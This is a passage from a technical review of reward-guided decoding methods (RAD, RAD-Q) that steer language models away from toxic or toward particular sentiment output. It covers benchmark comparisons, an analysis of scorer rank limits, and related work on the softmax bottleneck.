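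Deng and Raffel estimated the number of operations but did not report running times. *Large Language Models can be Strong Self-Detoxifiers* (Ko, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports measured time and memory use for RAD. With GPT-2 Large, generation took 2.1 hours without steering and 5.5 hours with RAD, and memory use rose from 3.1 to 4.3 gigabytes. With Llama-2 7B, the time rose from 2.9 to 5.6 hours and memory use from 15.5 to 16.7 gigabytes. These runs did not reuse earlier computation, so they overstate the time needed by an implementation that does, and they can't be used to check Deng and Raffel's estimates.

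### Detoxification

Deng and Raffel steered GPT-2 Large on the same 10,000 non-toxic prompts that Liu and colleagues used. They tried seven steering strengths at both k = 20 and k = 50.

| Method | Average maximum toxicity | Toxic rate | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large, unsteered | 0.384 | 25.7% | 11.3 |
| DExperts | 0.201 | 2.1% | 32.4 |
| Rectification | 0.180 | 1.4% | 25.1 |
| PPO (2022 toxicity scores) | 0.218 | 4.4% | 14.3 |
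| Quark (2022 toxicity scores) | 0.196 | 3.5% | 12.5 |
| RAD, k = 20, β = 10 | 0.265 | 7.6% | 12.5 |
| RAD, k = 20, β = 50 | 0.183 | 1.4% | 13.1 |
| RAD, k = 20, β = 100 | 0.148 | 0.5% | 13.7 |
| RAD, k = 20, β = 300 | 0.099 | 0.1% | 20.0 |
| RAD, k = 50, β = 100 | 0.146 | 0.4% | 19.0 |

Rectification, a one-pass method that lowers a token's probability according to the risk that toxic text will follow, was the strongest earlier decoding method in the comparison. At β = 50, RAD's output was about as toxic as Rectification's, with roughly half the perplexity. The diversity of RAD's output hardly changed up to β = 100.

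The toxicity results are solid. Troshin and colleagues reran RAD and scored the output with the mid-2024 version of Perspective. At k = 20 and β = 100, they got 0.149 and 0.5%.

RAD's fluency advantage is harder to judge. Raising β from 10 to 100 at k = 20 added only 1.2 points of perplexity, while raising k from 20 to 50 at β = 10 added 4.3, so the cutoff affected perplexity more than the steering did. The baselines used a different cutoff, nucleus sampling, which keeps the most likely tokens until their probabilities add up to 0.9. The older perplexity figures for GeDi and DExperts are not comparable either. RAD may well be more fluent than DExperts, but probably by a smaller margin than in the table.

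The comparison with retraining has a bigger problem, because PPO and Quark both used Perspective as the reward in training, and Perspective was also used to score the results. The figures for both methods come from *Quark* (Lu, Welleck and colleagues, 2022). PPO is a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Quark sorts the model's own texts into five groups by reward, trains the model on them with a group marker at the start of each text, and then generates new text using the best group's marker.

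Deng and Raffel rescored the other baselines in 2023 but kept the 2022 toxicity scores for PPO and Quark, because both had been optimized for the older version of Perspective and training with the new version would have produced different models. This is reasonable, but it leaves scores from two versions of the classifier in one table. Rescoring lowered the average maximum toxicity of unsteered GPT-2 from 0.527 to 0.384, and that of four steering and retraining methods by 28% to 37%. A similar drop would put Quark at 0.12 to 0.14, slightly better than RAD at β = 100 and with lower perplexity. The drop might have been smaller, since Quark's scores were more recent than the others and the new version could give worse scores to a model trained on the old one. The evidence is too weak to support the claim that RAD matches retraining on toxicity. Because the classifier changes over time, Pozzobon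 and colleagues had advised researchers to treat scores for unreleased text as outdated.

### Sentiment

For sentiment, Deng and Raffel fine-tuned the scorer on millions of Amazon product reviews and then on the SST-2 film reviews. They evaluated the generated text with a fixed public classifier, so drift is not an issue. The table covers steering from negative prompts towards positive text and from positive prompts towards negative text.

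| Method | Positive rate, negative prompts (higher is better) | Perplexity | Positive rate, positive prompts (lower is better) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DExperts | 36.4% | 25.8 | 36.0% | 45.9 |
| PPO | 43.1% | 15.2 | 32.2% | 15.5 |
| Quark | 46.6% | 14.5 | 27.5% | 14.7 |
| RAD, k = 20, β = 20 | 35.2% | 14.6 | 57.2% | 15.4 |
| RAD, k = 20, β = 60 | 53.2% | 25.1 | 44.8% | 25.5 |
| RAD, k = 50, β = 60 | 63.6% | 39.2 | 28.8% | 40.1 |

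RAD turned more negative prompts positive than any other method, but only at high perplexity. At about the same perplexity as Quark, it turned 35% positive, compared with Quark's 47%. Some of that gap may come from Quark's having trained on the judge's own scores. RAD did clearly better than DExperts on negative prompts, and the true gap may be even larger. Liu and colleagues reported a perplexity of 45.8 for DExperts on these prompts, but the table by Lu and colleagues and RAD's table both give 25.8, which looks like a copying error.

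Steering towards negative text worked less well. At k = 20, raising β from 50 to 60 reduced the positive rate only from 45.5% to 44.8%. By then RAD was probably choosing the most negative of the 20 candidates, and few of them were negative enough. With 50 candidates the rate fell to 28.8%, but perplexity rose to 40 and the compute factor to 7.

Toxicity and sentiment are also fairly easy to steer, because individual words often reveal them. Whether an answer is correct or follows an instruction can depend on the whole text, and Deng and Raffel left such tasks to future work.

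### Larger base models

Deng and Raffel repeated the detoxification test on four LLaMA models from 2023, with 7 to 65 billion parameters, using the same GPT-2 Small scorer and k = 20. Size made little difference among these models. At β = 100, average maximum toxicity fell from 0.338 to 0.221 for the 7B model and from 0.337 to 0.232 for the 65B model. The same β reduced toxicity much more for GPT-2 Large, from 0.384 to 0.148. At β = 500, the 65B model reached 0.133, but its perplexity rose from 10.4 to 28.6.

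Deng and Raffel suspect the tokenizer is responsible, because LLaMA and GPT-2 split text differently and the scorer may receive token sequences unlike those in its training data. They recommend using a small model from the base model's family as the scorer. Troshin and colleagues later used TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model with the same tokenizer, as the scorer for Llama-2 7B, and average maximum toxicity was 0.123 at β = 100. This fits the tokenizer explanation, but TinyLlama is also about nine times the size of GPT-2 Small, which could account for some of the improvement.

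The low compute factor of 1.03× therefore comes from the setup that steered less effectively, with a scorer about 0.1% of the size of the base model. Using TinyLlama with Llama-2 7B gives a factor of about 4. Using it with a 65-billion-parameter base model would give about 1.3, which may be acceptable, but neither team tested that combination.

RAD also leaves more toxicity when the prompts are harder. Ko and colleagues tested it on a subset of RealToxicityPrompts that reliably draws toxic text from language models. With Llama-2 7B at β = 500, RAD lowered average maximum toxicity from 0.87 to 0.48, but half of the prompts still produced at least one toxic continuation in 25. Their own method, SASA, reached 0.43 at about the same perplexity. SASA needs no second model because it applies a linear classifier to the base model's internal representations. RAD did better on non-toxic prompts with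 GPT-2 Large, where its average maximum toxicity was 0.11 and SASA's was 0.19 at a perplexity of about 10.

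## What a low-rank scorer can and cannot represent

A one-pass scorer avoids RAD's separate run for every candidate, but it has to summarize the prefix in a single vector of d numbers. Troshin and colleagues worked out how this limits the scores the model can produce. The limit restricts steering much less than it first appears to.

### Reward training as an incomplete table

Their analysis starts from a table they call the reward matrix. It has one row for every prefix and one column for every token in the vocabulary, or 50,257 columns for GPT-2. Each cell holds the reward for continuing that prefix with that token.

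The training data fill in very little of the matrix, which has a row for each prefix and a column for each possible next token. A labelled comment of 30 tokens fills 30 cells, each in a different row, because each token follows a different prefix. The row for "The" has many known cells, since thousands of comments begin that way. A 15-token prefix usually occurs in only one comment, so its row has one known cell and 50,256 unknown ones. If several comments share a cell, its value is the weighted average of their labels.

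Training a scorer with squared error amounts to fitting the known cells, from which the scorer must then infer the rest. This problem is called matrix completion. The unknown cells matter most in practice because the base model writes new text. Decoding therefore mostly uses cells that no comment filled, often in rows that are not in the training data.

### Rank and minimal rank

The rank of a table is the smallest number of patterns that will produce every row when multiplied by suitable numbers and added together. Here is a small reward matrix without missing cells:

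| Prefix | awful | great | okay |
|---|---|---|---|
| The food was | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| The food was not | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Some say the food was | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.5 |

Every row is the pattern (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) plus a multiple of (−0.4, 0.4, 0). The multiple is 1 in the first row, −1 in the second and 0.5 in the third, so the table has rank 2. The word "not" reverses the order of the candidates but adds no new pattern, so context can change the scores a lot without raising the rank much. High rank requires many contexts that order the tokens in unrelated ways.

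For an incomplete table, Troshin and colleagues define the minimal rank as the lowest rank that any way of filling the gaps can achieve:

$$\min \operatorname{rank}_{\Omega}(R) = \min \bigl\{ \operatorname{rank}(\hat{R}) : \hat{R}[x,v] = R[x,v] \text{ for all } (x,v) \in \Omega \bigr\}$$

R is the reward matrix, Ω is the set of known cells, and R̂ is a completed matrix. A looser version, the minimal ε-rank, allows a mean squared error of up to ε on the known cells.

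Missing cells often make the minimal rank very low. If each row has only one known cell, copying its value across the row gives a table of rank 1, because every row is then a multiple of (1, 1, ..., 1). A scorer that produced this table would be useless, since it would give all candidates the same reward and leave the probabilities unchanged. The minimal rank is also 1 if each token has the same reward in every context, because all the rows are then identical. This kind of scorer does steer generation, like a fixed list of good and bad words.

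Even one missing cell usually allows a table to have a lower rank. Suppose a table has the rows (0.2, 0.4) and (0.4, ?). Filling the gap with 0.8 makes the second row twice the first, so the rank is 1 instead of 2. Troshin and colleagues prove that for a square table of random numbers with one missing cell, with probability 1, some value will lower the rank. The exceptions are tables whose other cells cancel the influence of the missing one, such as (?, 1) and (1, 0), where no value lowers the rank.

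### The limit on a one-pass scorer

A one-pass scorer with a linear output layer computes each score as

$$\hat{r}(v \mid x) = h_1(x)\,a_1(v) + h_2(x)\,a_2(v) + \dots + h_d(x)\,a_d(v)$$

The scorer summarizes a prefix x as d numbers, h₁(x) to h_d(x), and stores d numbers, a₁(v) to a_d(v), for each token v. Listing a₁(v) for every token in the vocabulary gives a vector as long as a row of the table, and doing the same for the other stored numbers gives d vectors in total. The row for x is the sum of these vectors after the first is multiplied by h₁(x), the second by h₂(x), and so on. Every row is built from the same d vectors, so the table's rank is at most d.

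In matrix notation, the table is R̂ = HA, where H has d columns and A has d rows. A product's rank can't exceed that of either factor, so R̂ has rank at most d. A deeper or better-trained network produces better values of h, but it still has only d patterns to combine. Troshin and colleagues add a separate baseline score for the prefix to their one-pass scorer, RAD-Q, but this score is also linear in h, so it doesn't raise the limit.

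For a scorer built from GPT-2 Small, d is 768. If the minimal rank of the known cells is above 768, the scorer can't reproduce them all exactly. A per-candidate scorer has no such limit, because its nonlinear layers process the candidate too. The GenARM paper, which describes another one-pass scorer, proves that the two designs are equally expressive, but Troshin and colleagues point out that the proof assumes the scorer can produce any logits.

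The rank limit applies in this form only to a scorer with a single linear output. DExperts subtracts one model's logits from another's, so the rank of its score table can reach the sum of the two hidden sizes, or 1,536 with two GPT-2 Small experts. GeDi applies a nonlinear logistic function to the difference between two models' outputs, so its score table can have an even higher rank.

### A rule that requires full rank

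To show that a realistic rule can exceed the limit, Troshin and colleagues use a list of allowed and blocked names. Each text mentions one person. It gets a reward of 1 if the full name is allowed and 0 if it is blocked, and some combinations never occur in the data. With three first names and three surnames, the table might look like this:

| Prefix ends in | Adams | Brown | Clark |
|---|---|---|---|
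| Anna | 1 | ? | ? |
| Ben | 0 | 1 | ? |
| Clara | 0 | 0 | 1 |

A third of the cells are missing, but no way of filling them brings the rank below 3. If the rank were lower, some combination of the rows would cancel out to zero, with at least one of the multipliers a, b and c different from zero:

$$a \cdot \text{Anna} + b \cdot \text{Ben} + c \cdot \text{Clara} = (0, 0, 0)$$

In the Adams column, the rows contain 1, 0 and 0, so a must be 0. Since a is 0, we can ignore Anna's row. The Brown column then has 1 for Ben and 0 for Clara, so b must be 0 too, and the Clark column makes c equal to 0. All three multipliers are zero, which contradicts the assumption. The question marks don't affect the argument, because each one is in a row whose multiplier is already 0 when we reach its column. The same steps work for any number of names, so a list of 1,024 pairs has a minimal rank of 1,024, even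 though almost half of its cells are missing.

Troshin and colleagues trained both kinds of scorer on a synthetic table of this type with 1,024 pairs, using GPT-2 Small. The per-candidate scorer reached a mean squared error below 0.000005, while the one-pass scorer stayed above 0.0001. Predicting 0 everywhere would give about 0.002, since only 1,024 of the 524,800 known cells contain a 1. The experiment confirms that a per-candidate scorer can learn a table whose rank is higher than its hidden size.

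It is less clear that rank explains the one-pass scorer's error. The proof rules out an exact match, but an approximate match may need far fewer patterns. *Low-Rank Matrix Approximation with Weights or Missing Data is NP-hard* (2010) gives an example that is the two-name version of this table, with rows (1, ?) and (0, 1), where the ? can be any number. No table of rank 1 matches it exactly, but the rows (1, 100) and (0.01, 1) come very close, and they have rank 1 because the first is 100 times the second. Replacing 100 with a larger number, and 0.01 with that number's reciprocal, makes the error arbitrarily small.

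The large table can be filled the same way, by splitting the 1,024 pairs into 512 groups of two, using this block for each group and putting zeros everywhere else. The result has rank 512, below the limit of 768, and a mean squared error of about 0.0000001 on the known cells. That error is a thousandth of the level the one-pass scorer failed to reach, so the rank limit cannot be the only cause of the scorer's error. Training may have failed to find the good solutions. Troshin and colleagues also froze the token embeddings of their scorers in the text-generation experiments, and if they did so here, that limited the patterns the scorer could represent.

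However, nobody would want to use the rank-512 table, because a table can fit the known cells almost perfectly and still be very wrong about the others. In the small version, "Anna Brown" never occurs in the data but gets a reward of 100, while every known reward is 0 or 1. Any reasonable steering strength would make the system write that name whenever it was among the candidates.

### Is low rank enough for real rewards?

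The name list shows that a high-rank task is possible. Troshin and colleagues argue that detoxification and sentiment control are not high-rank, citing one measurement of the training data and one of RAD.

They searched for low-rank tables that fit the known cells in the data. Finding the minimal rank is computationally intractable in general, but it is at most the rank of any table that fits. They could leave out every row with a single known cell, because such rows together need only one extra pattern, (1, 1, ..., 1). So they tested ranks one short of a multiple of 256 and reserved the last pattern for the omitted rows. The typical errors below are the square roots of their mean squared errors.

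| Rank | Toxicity: mean squared error | Typical error | Sentiment: mean squared error | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (all zeros) | 0.046 | 0.21 | 0.49 | 0.70 |
| 255 | 0.000034 | 0.006 | 0.00034 | 0.018 |
| 511 | 0.0000077 | 0.003 | 0.000097 | 0.010 |
| 767 | 0.00000047 | 0.0007 | 0.00000066 | 0.0008 |

A rank of 768 is therefore enough to fit both datasets almost exactly, and the remaining errors have little effect on steering. At β = 100, a typical toxicity error changes a token's relative probability by about 7% at rank 767 and by a factor of 1.8 at rank 255. The effect at rank 255 is noticeable, but the scorer has much larger errors from other causes. RAD's mean squared error on unseen comments was 0.0147, more than 400 times that of the rank-255 table on the comments it was fitted to.

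This evidence is weak because sparse data would have given a similar result almost regardless of the rewards. The reasoning about rows with one known cell extends to rows with several. Suppose no row has more than m known cells, and each token has a vector of m numbers such that any m of these vectors are linearly independent. (The vectors 1, t, t², ..., with a different t for each token, have this property.) Matching the known cells of a row then means solving at most m equations in m unknowns, which is always possible. The minimal rank is therefore at most m, even if the rewards are random numbers.

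So the toxicity data can have a minimal rank above 768 only if some prefixes have more than 768 different next tokens. Such prefixes are presumably very short openings, such as "I" or "The". The fit at rank 767 mainly shows that the dataset has few of them. The fit at rank 255 is more informative because more rows have over 255 known cells, but it too concerns the beginnings of comments and provides little information about the cells that matter in the middle of a text.

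Measuring RAD avoids this problem because a trained scorer can fill in every cell. Troshin and colleagues sampled prefixes from the training data and ran RAD on each one with every token in the vocabulary, which takes about 50 million evaluations for 1,000 prefixes. As they added more prefixes, the measured rank stayed below the hidden size of 768 (the paper prints 764). RAD can represent higher-rank tables, as the name test showed, but it had not learned to do so on either task.

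This is better evidence, but "rank" here means numerical rank. A computer can't measure exact rank, because rounding errors make every pattern appear to be present to some tiny degree. The standard remedy is to compute the singular values, which measure the strength of each pattern, and to ignore those below a cutoff:

$$\text{cutoff} = \max(m, n) \cdot \epsilon \cdot \sigma_1$$

Here m and n are the dimensions of the table, ε is the rounding precision of the number format, and σ₁ is the largest singular value. With 50,257 columns and 32-bit numbers, the cutoff is at least 0.6% of σ₁. When all rewards are positive, the strongest pattern, whose strength is σ₁, is roughly the average reward, which has no effect on steering. The procedure therefore discards patterns for being weak relative to an irrelevant one. One discarded pattern hardly matters, but a thousand just below the cutoff could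 together have 19% of the strength of the largest. Nothing suggests that RAD's table has that many, but a better test would reduce the table to a given rank and measure how much the sampling probabilities change.

The other reservation is that both tasks suit a low-rank scorer. "Idiot" is rude and "delicious" is positive after almost any prefix, so both reward matrices are close to the case in which each token has a fixed reward. Negation and sarcasm complicate this, but negation mostly reverses an existing pattern, as in the restaurant example. Rewards for factual accuracy are much more like the name list, since knowing the right word after "The capital of France is" doesn't help a scorer predict the right word after "The capital of Peru is". Troshin and colleagues warn against assuming low rank for other rewards. They also leave open whether some kinds of toxicity need high rank, such as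 insults made of words that are harmless on their own.

### Order matters more than exact values

All of these tests measure whether a scorer can reproduce the reward matrix exactly or nearly so. Steering only requires the scorer to rank the right candidates above the wrong ones by a wide enough margin, though the scores themselves may be quite wrong.

The name list shows how much easier this is. Place n vectors of length 1 at equal distances around a circle, and assign each one to a first name and also to its matching surname. The score is then the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, so it is 1 for a matching pair and lower for all others. With three pairs, the scores are:

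| | Adams | Brown | Clark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Ben | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| Clara | −0.5 | −0.5 | 1 |

This table has rank 2, since each row is the negative of the sum of the other two. It steers exactly as well as a rank-3 table with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, because adding a constant to a row never changes the probabilities, and adding 0.5 to every cell gives 1.5 for matches and 0 for the rest.

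Two dimensions are enough to put the matching surname first for any n, but the margin shrinks quickly. The closest wrong surname is one step around the circle, so the margin is

$$1 - \cos\frac{2\pi}{n} \approx \frac{2\pi^2}{n^2}$$

With 1,024 pairs, the right surname scores only about 0.00002 higher than its nearest rival. Even β = 500, the highest value in the RAD experiments, would raise its probability relative to that rival by less than 1%. A tenfold increase would take a β of about 120,000. Many systems also use 16-bit numbers, which are too coarse to represent 1 and 0.99998 as different scores.

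More dimensions solve this problem. If the 1,024 vectors point in random directions in a space of 768 dimensions, any two of them are nearly at right angles. Wrong pairs typically score about 0.04 in magnitude, and the highest score among them is likely to be below 0.2, which would put every matching surname first by more than 0.8. This table would enforce the rule very well despite its poor mean squared error of about 0.0013, which is over ten times the level that the one-pass scorer failed to reach in the synthetic test.

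A low-rank scorer can even give exact scores if only the candidates' scores matter. With k = 20, decoding reads only 20 cells in each row. By the argument about rows with few known cells, a table of rank 20 can hold the correct rewards for all the candidates after every prefix. A hidden size of 768 is far larger than 20 or 50, so rank alone never prevents a one-pass scorer from steering correctly among that many candidates.

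Learning to do this is harder, because the scorer must infer from the prefix which tokens the base model is likely to propose, then encode their rewards in one vector without receiving any of those tokens as input. A per-candidate scorer only scores a candidate it receives as input. This difference in difficulty probably matters more than the difference in rank.

Basri and Jacobs (2026), in *The Softmax Bottleneck Does Not Limit the Probabilities of the Most Likely Tokens*, reach a similar conclusion about language models. They prove that even a randomly chosen output layer can give accurate probabilities to a fairly large number of top tokens. The task is harder for a language model in one respect, because it must also keep the scores of thousands of unsuitable tokens low, whereas in guided decoding the base model has already done this.

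### The softmax bottleneck in language models

The rank limit was known in language modeling long before anyone applied it to rewards. In *Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck*, Yang, Dai and colleagues (2017) considered a table of the true next-token log probabilities, with a row for each context and a column for each token. An ordinary language model also multiplies a vector of d numbers by a matrix of token vectors. If the table's rank is greater than d + 1, the model must get the probabilities wrong in at least one context. The extra 1 arises because softmax ignores a constant added to every entry in a row, and adding such constants changes the table's rank by at most one.

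Yang and colleagues suspected that the true table has a very high rank, because the meaning of a word depends so much on its context. After "north", the word "korea" is likely in an article on international politics but not in a textbook on American history. They tested the idea with a model that averages the probabilities from 15 softmax layers. This operation is nonlinear, so the limit on rank does not apply. On a small newspaper corpus with a vocabulary of 10,000, an ordinary model's table had a rank of 400, equal to its hidden size, while the new model's table had a rank of 9,981, and perplexity fell from 58.95 to 55.97.

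Some of that gain came from something other than rank. A control model that averaged the vectors before a single softmax had a rank of only 280 and reached 57.55. On a second corpus, though, the control did slightly worse than the ordinary model, while the high-rank model did clearly better. So the extra rank probably helped these models, which summarized a prefix in a few hundred numbers.

Newer work casts doubt on the claim that language needs a very high rank. Izzo (2026), in *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions*, took about 84,000 strings from the training data of the Pythia models and counted which tokens followed each one. A table of logits with rank 2,560, fitted directly to these counts, matched them much more closely than any Pythia model did, including one with 12 billion parameters, so the output layer did not keep the models from matching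 their data on these strings. Izzo cautions that the low-rank fit might not hold up on a much larger sample, and that the models made about 300 billion predictions in training. Some of the strings probably also had few distinct continuations, which makes them easy to fit for the same reason that sparse rewards are.

Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025) studied a much wider table in *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*. Each row is still a prompt, but each column is a possible continuation plus the token after it, so a row describes how the model would continue the text over many tokens. The limit on single-token logits does not force this table to have low rank, but its singular values still fell steadily in every trained model they tested. For OLMo-7b, an open model with 7 billion parameters, the i-th singular value was roughly proportional to 1/i^0.536.

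If the exponent is above 0.5, a fixed number of patterns can approximate the table to a given accuracy however large the table grows. Below 0.5, the required number grows with the table. An untrained version of a smaller OLMo model had an exponent of 0.374, so the structure comes from training. But 0.536 is only just above the threshold. If the same decline continued indefinitely, the strongest 1,000 patterns would still leave out more than half of the table's total squared size, so "approximately low rank" describes these models fairly only if a rough approximation is acceptable. The result is also limited to the logits of language models, and no one has made the same measurement for a reward that depends heavily on context.

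*Lost in Backpropagation* (Godey and Artzi, 2026) argues that the output layer does more harm by weakening the training signal than by ruling out some probabilities. The paper uses the circle construction to prove that two dimensions are enough for a model to give the most likely token its correct probability. During training, however, the error signal for tens of thousands of tokens must pass back through this narrow layer to reach the rest of the network. In five model families, including GPT-2 and Llama 3, the signal lost between 95% and 99% of its size on the way.

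To test whether losing training signal matters, Godey and Artzi trained eight models that differed only in the rank of the output layer, which ranged from 32 to 4,096. The rank-4,096 model needed 700 million tokens to reach the loss that the rank-32 model reached after 11 billion. The two highest ranks, 2,048 and 4,096, had similar average benchmark scores of 50.5 and 50.8. The experiment can't fully separate the effect of the training signal from that of expressiveness, because a rank-32 layer also restricts what the model can represent.

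A second experiment does separate them. Godey and Artzi invented a language in which every text is one repeated token, so the model only has to copy the previous token. Two dimensions are enough in principle, and their model had 576. It learned the language easily with a vocabulary of 1,024 tokens. With 131,072 tokens, it failed at every learning rate they tried, although each token occurred about 300 times on average in the training data.

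The percentages may not carry over to reward models. A language model's training signal covers the whole vocabulary at every position, while a scorer trained like RAD gets one label for one token, so much less information has to pass through the layer. In either case, though, training can fail to find a solution that exists. The test with 1,024 names may be an example, since a table of rank 512 would have fitted the known cells almost perfectly, but training the one-pass scorer did not produce it.

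## RAD-Q: training a one-pass scorer to imitate RAD

RAD's scores have low rank on both toxicity and sentiment, so a one-pass scorer could in principle reproduce them, though training might not find one that does. In *ARM*, Troshin, Niculae and Fokkens (2024) built a one-pass scorer on GPT-2 Small, the model RAD uses, and trained one version of it to copy RAD's predictions. They first called it ARM, for autoregressive reward model, and later renamed it RAD-Q.

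### A baseline plus a change for each token

RAD-Q's score for token v after prefix x has two parts:

$$\hat r(v \mid x) = \underbrace{w \cdot h(x)}_{\text{baseline}} + \underbrace{(W h(x)) \cdot e_v}_{\text{change for } v}$$

Here h(x) is a vector of d numbers that summarizes the prefix. The baseline estimates the reward of the finished text from the prefix alone, and the second part estimates how much token v would raise or lower that reward. Training adjusts the d numbers in w and the d × d numbers in W. It does not change e_v, the embedding GPT-2 already stores for token v.

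Suppose d is 2, the prefix is "The food was", the baseline is 0.5 and Wh(x) is (0.5, −0.5). If the embeddings are (−0.4, 0.4) for "awful", (0.4, −0.4) for "great" and (0.1, 0.1) for "okay", the changes from the baseline are −0.4, 0.4 and 0, so the scores are 0.1, 0.9 and 0.5. A rarer word such as "superb", whose embedding is (0.35, −0.42), scores 0.885 even if it never occurred in the training data, because its embedding is close to that of "great".

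Reusing the embeddings leaves far fewer weights to train. W has about 590,000 when d is 768, while a new output layer for GPT-2's vocabulary would have 38.6 million, most of them belonging to tokens that seldom appear in the labelled text. Han, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Value Augmented Sampling for Language Model Alignment and Personalization*, put such a layer on Llama-2 7B and concluded that rare tokens could get arbitrary scores because training had hardly changed their weights. The drawback of frozen embeddings is that two tokens with nearly identical embeddings must get nearly identical changes, even if one is an insult and the other is not.

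The baseline is the same for every candidate, so it matters only in training. It can account for the abuse that has already appeared in a comment, so the change for a harmless word in the middle can stay near zero. Without the baseline, that word would need a high toxicity score of its own because the label for the whole comment is high.

### Labels, distillation and a penalty

Troshin and colleagues trained RAD-Q in two ways. The first uses the labels directly, with RAD's weighted squared error, which gives later positions more weight. For detoxification, they trained on the same two million comments with seven labels at once, including insults, threats and obscenity. Each label had its own w and W, but decoding used only the pair for toxicity.

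The second way is distillation, which means training one model (the student) to reproduce the outputs of another (the teacher). The teacher was the toxicity scorer that Deng and Raffel had released. It read each training comment and gave a score after every token, and the student had to match those scores:

$$L_{\text{distil}} = \frac{1}{l} \sum_{t=1}^{l} \bigl(\hat r_t - r_t^{\text{RAD}}\bigr)^2$$

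The student's task is harder than RAD's. RAD computes its score at position t with a network that processes token t, while the student must predict that score from the earlier tokens and the embedding of token t. The imitation loss weights all positions equally, unlike the label loss.

At each position, this loss uses only the token that occurs in the comment, although the teacher could have scored other tokens. Distillation therefore fills no more cells of the reward matrix than label training does.

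A penalty gives the scorer some guidance about the other tokens. At every position, training picks one token u at random from the whole vocabulary and adds the square of its change to the loss:

$$L_{\text{penalty}} = \mathbb{E}_{u}\Bigl[\bigl((W h(x)) \cdot e_u\bigr)^2\Bigr]$$

Most random tokens are unrelated to the prefix, so the penalty pushes the scorer towards predicting no change unless the training data support a change. The scorer can then abstain by predicting changes close to zero for all k candidates, which leaves the base model's probabilities nearly unchanged.

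### Detoxifying GPT-2 Large

Troshin and colleagues used the same 10,000 non-toxic prompts as the earlier experiments, again with 25 continuations per prompt, and scored the text with Perspective in June and July 2024. They also reran RAD, so all the scores below come from about the same version of Perspective. All rows use k = 20.

| Scorer | β | Average maximum toxicity | Toxic rate | Perplexity | MAUVE |
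|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAD | 50 | 0.184 | 1.4% | 12.09 | 0.95 |
| RAD | 100 | 0.149 | 0.5% | 12.64 | 0.93 |
| RAD | 200 | 0.115 | 0.2% | 14.98 | 0.84 |
| RAD | 300 | 0.099 | 0.1% | 19.08 | 0.69 |
| RAD-Q, distilled | 50 | 0.212 | 4.3% | 11.98 | 0.95 |
| RAD-Q, distilled | 100 | 0.160 | 1.9% | 12.67 | 0.95 |
| RAD-Q, distilled | 200 | 0.117 | 0.5% | 15.78 | 0.88 |
| RAD-Q, distilled | 300 | 0.097 | 0.2% | 24.53 | 0.75 |
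| RAD-Q, labels only | 50 | 0.185 | 1.4% | 12.26 | 0.96 |
| RAD-Q, labels only | 100 | 0.143 | 0.4% | 14.79 | 0.93 |
| RAD-Q, labels only | 200 | 0.113 | 0.2% | 25.31 | 0.82 |
| RAD-Q, labels only | 300 | 0.102 | 0.2% | 45.82 | 0.65 |

It is again more useful to compare rows with about the same perplexity or toxicity than rows with the same β. At a perplexity of about 12.65, RAD reaches a toxicity of 0.149 and the distilled scorer 0.160. RAD would reach 0.160 at a perplexity of about 12.5, based on linear interpolation between its rows for β = 50 and β = 100, so the difference in fluency is very small.

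The gap in toxic rate is bigger. At the same perplexity, 1.9% of prompts (about 190) produced at least one toxic continuation with the distilled scorer, compared with 0.5% (about 50) with RAD. The distilled scorer needs β = 200 to reach 0.5%, which raises its perplexity to 15.78. Troshin and colleagues describe the two scorers as performing on par, which is fair for the average but less fair for an operator who mainly cares about the worst outputs.

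In one of the paper's examples, a prompt from a more toxic context breaks off in the middle of an attacker's text message. The most toxic of the distilled scorer's 25 continuations scored 0.86 at β = 10 and 0.89 at β = 50, where it was still a death threat. The highest toxicity score fell to 0.47 at β = 100 and 0.24 at β = 300.

Under very strong steering, the two measures of fluency rank RAD and the distilled scorer differently. At β = 300 the distilled scorer has a much worse perplexity than RAD (24.53 against 19.08) but a better MAUVE score (0.75 against 0.69). MAUVE here measures how closely the steered text resembles continuations from unsteered GPT-2, which were used as the reference texts. The distilled scorer may produce a few garbled continuations that raise its average perplexity, while RAD moves its continuations as a whole further from the base model's usual output, but the published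 averages can't confirm this or rule it out.

The scorer trained only on labels does surprisingly well under mild steering. At β = 50 it nearly matches RAD on toxicity, toxic rate and perplexity, and is at least as good as the distilled scorer. It falls behind once toxicity has to go below about 0.15. At β = 300 its perplexity is 45.82, nearly twice the distilled scorer's, and its text is slightly more toxic.

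Troshin and colleagues also scored the text with a public RoBERTa toxicity classifier, which anyone can run after Perspective closes. It flags many more continuations than Perspective but ranks the methods similarly. At β = 100, the toxic rate is 7.0% for the distilled scorer and 5.2% for RAD. At β = 300, the distilled scorer has a slightly lower average maximum toxicity than RAD (0.022 against 0.027), while the label-trained scorer's is much higher, at 0.050.

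### Larger scorers and LLaMA-2

For LLaMA-2, a family of Meta models from 2023, Troshin and colleagues built both kinds of scorer on TinyLlama, so the two are the same size. To do this, they trained a new version of RAD.

| Base model | β | RAD: toxicity | RAD: toxic rate | RAD: perplexity | Distilled: toxicity | Distilled: toxic rate | Distilled: perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 50 | 0.162 | 1.0% | 22.62 | 0.181 | 2.2% | 23.16 |
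| 7B | 100 | 0.123 | 0.4% | 27.69 | 0.142 | 1.0% | 25.28 |
| 7B | 300 | 0.072 | 0.2% | 53.68 | 0.082 | 0.2% | 47.13 |
| 13B | 50 | 0.169 | 1.2% | 23.74 | 0.188 | 2.7% | 23.58 |
| 13B | 100 | 0.128 | 0.4% | 31.25 | 0.148 | 1.3% | 27.59 |
| 13B | 300 | 0.075 | 0.1% | 60.82 | 0.086 | 0.3% | 55.53 |

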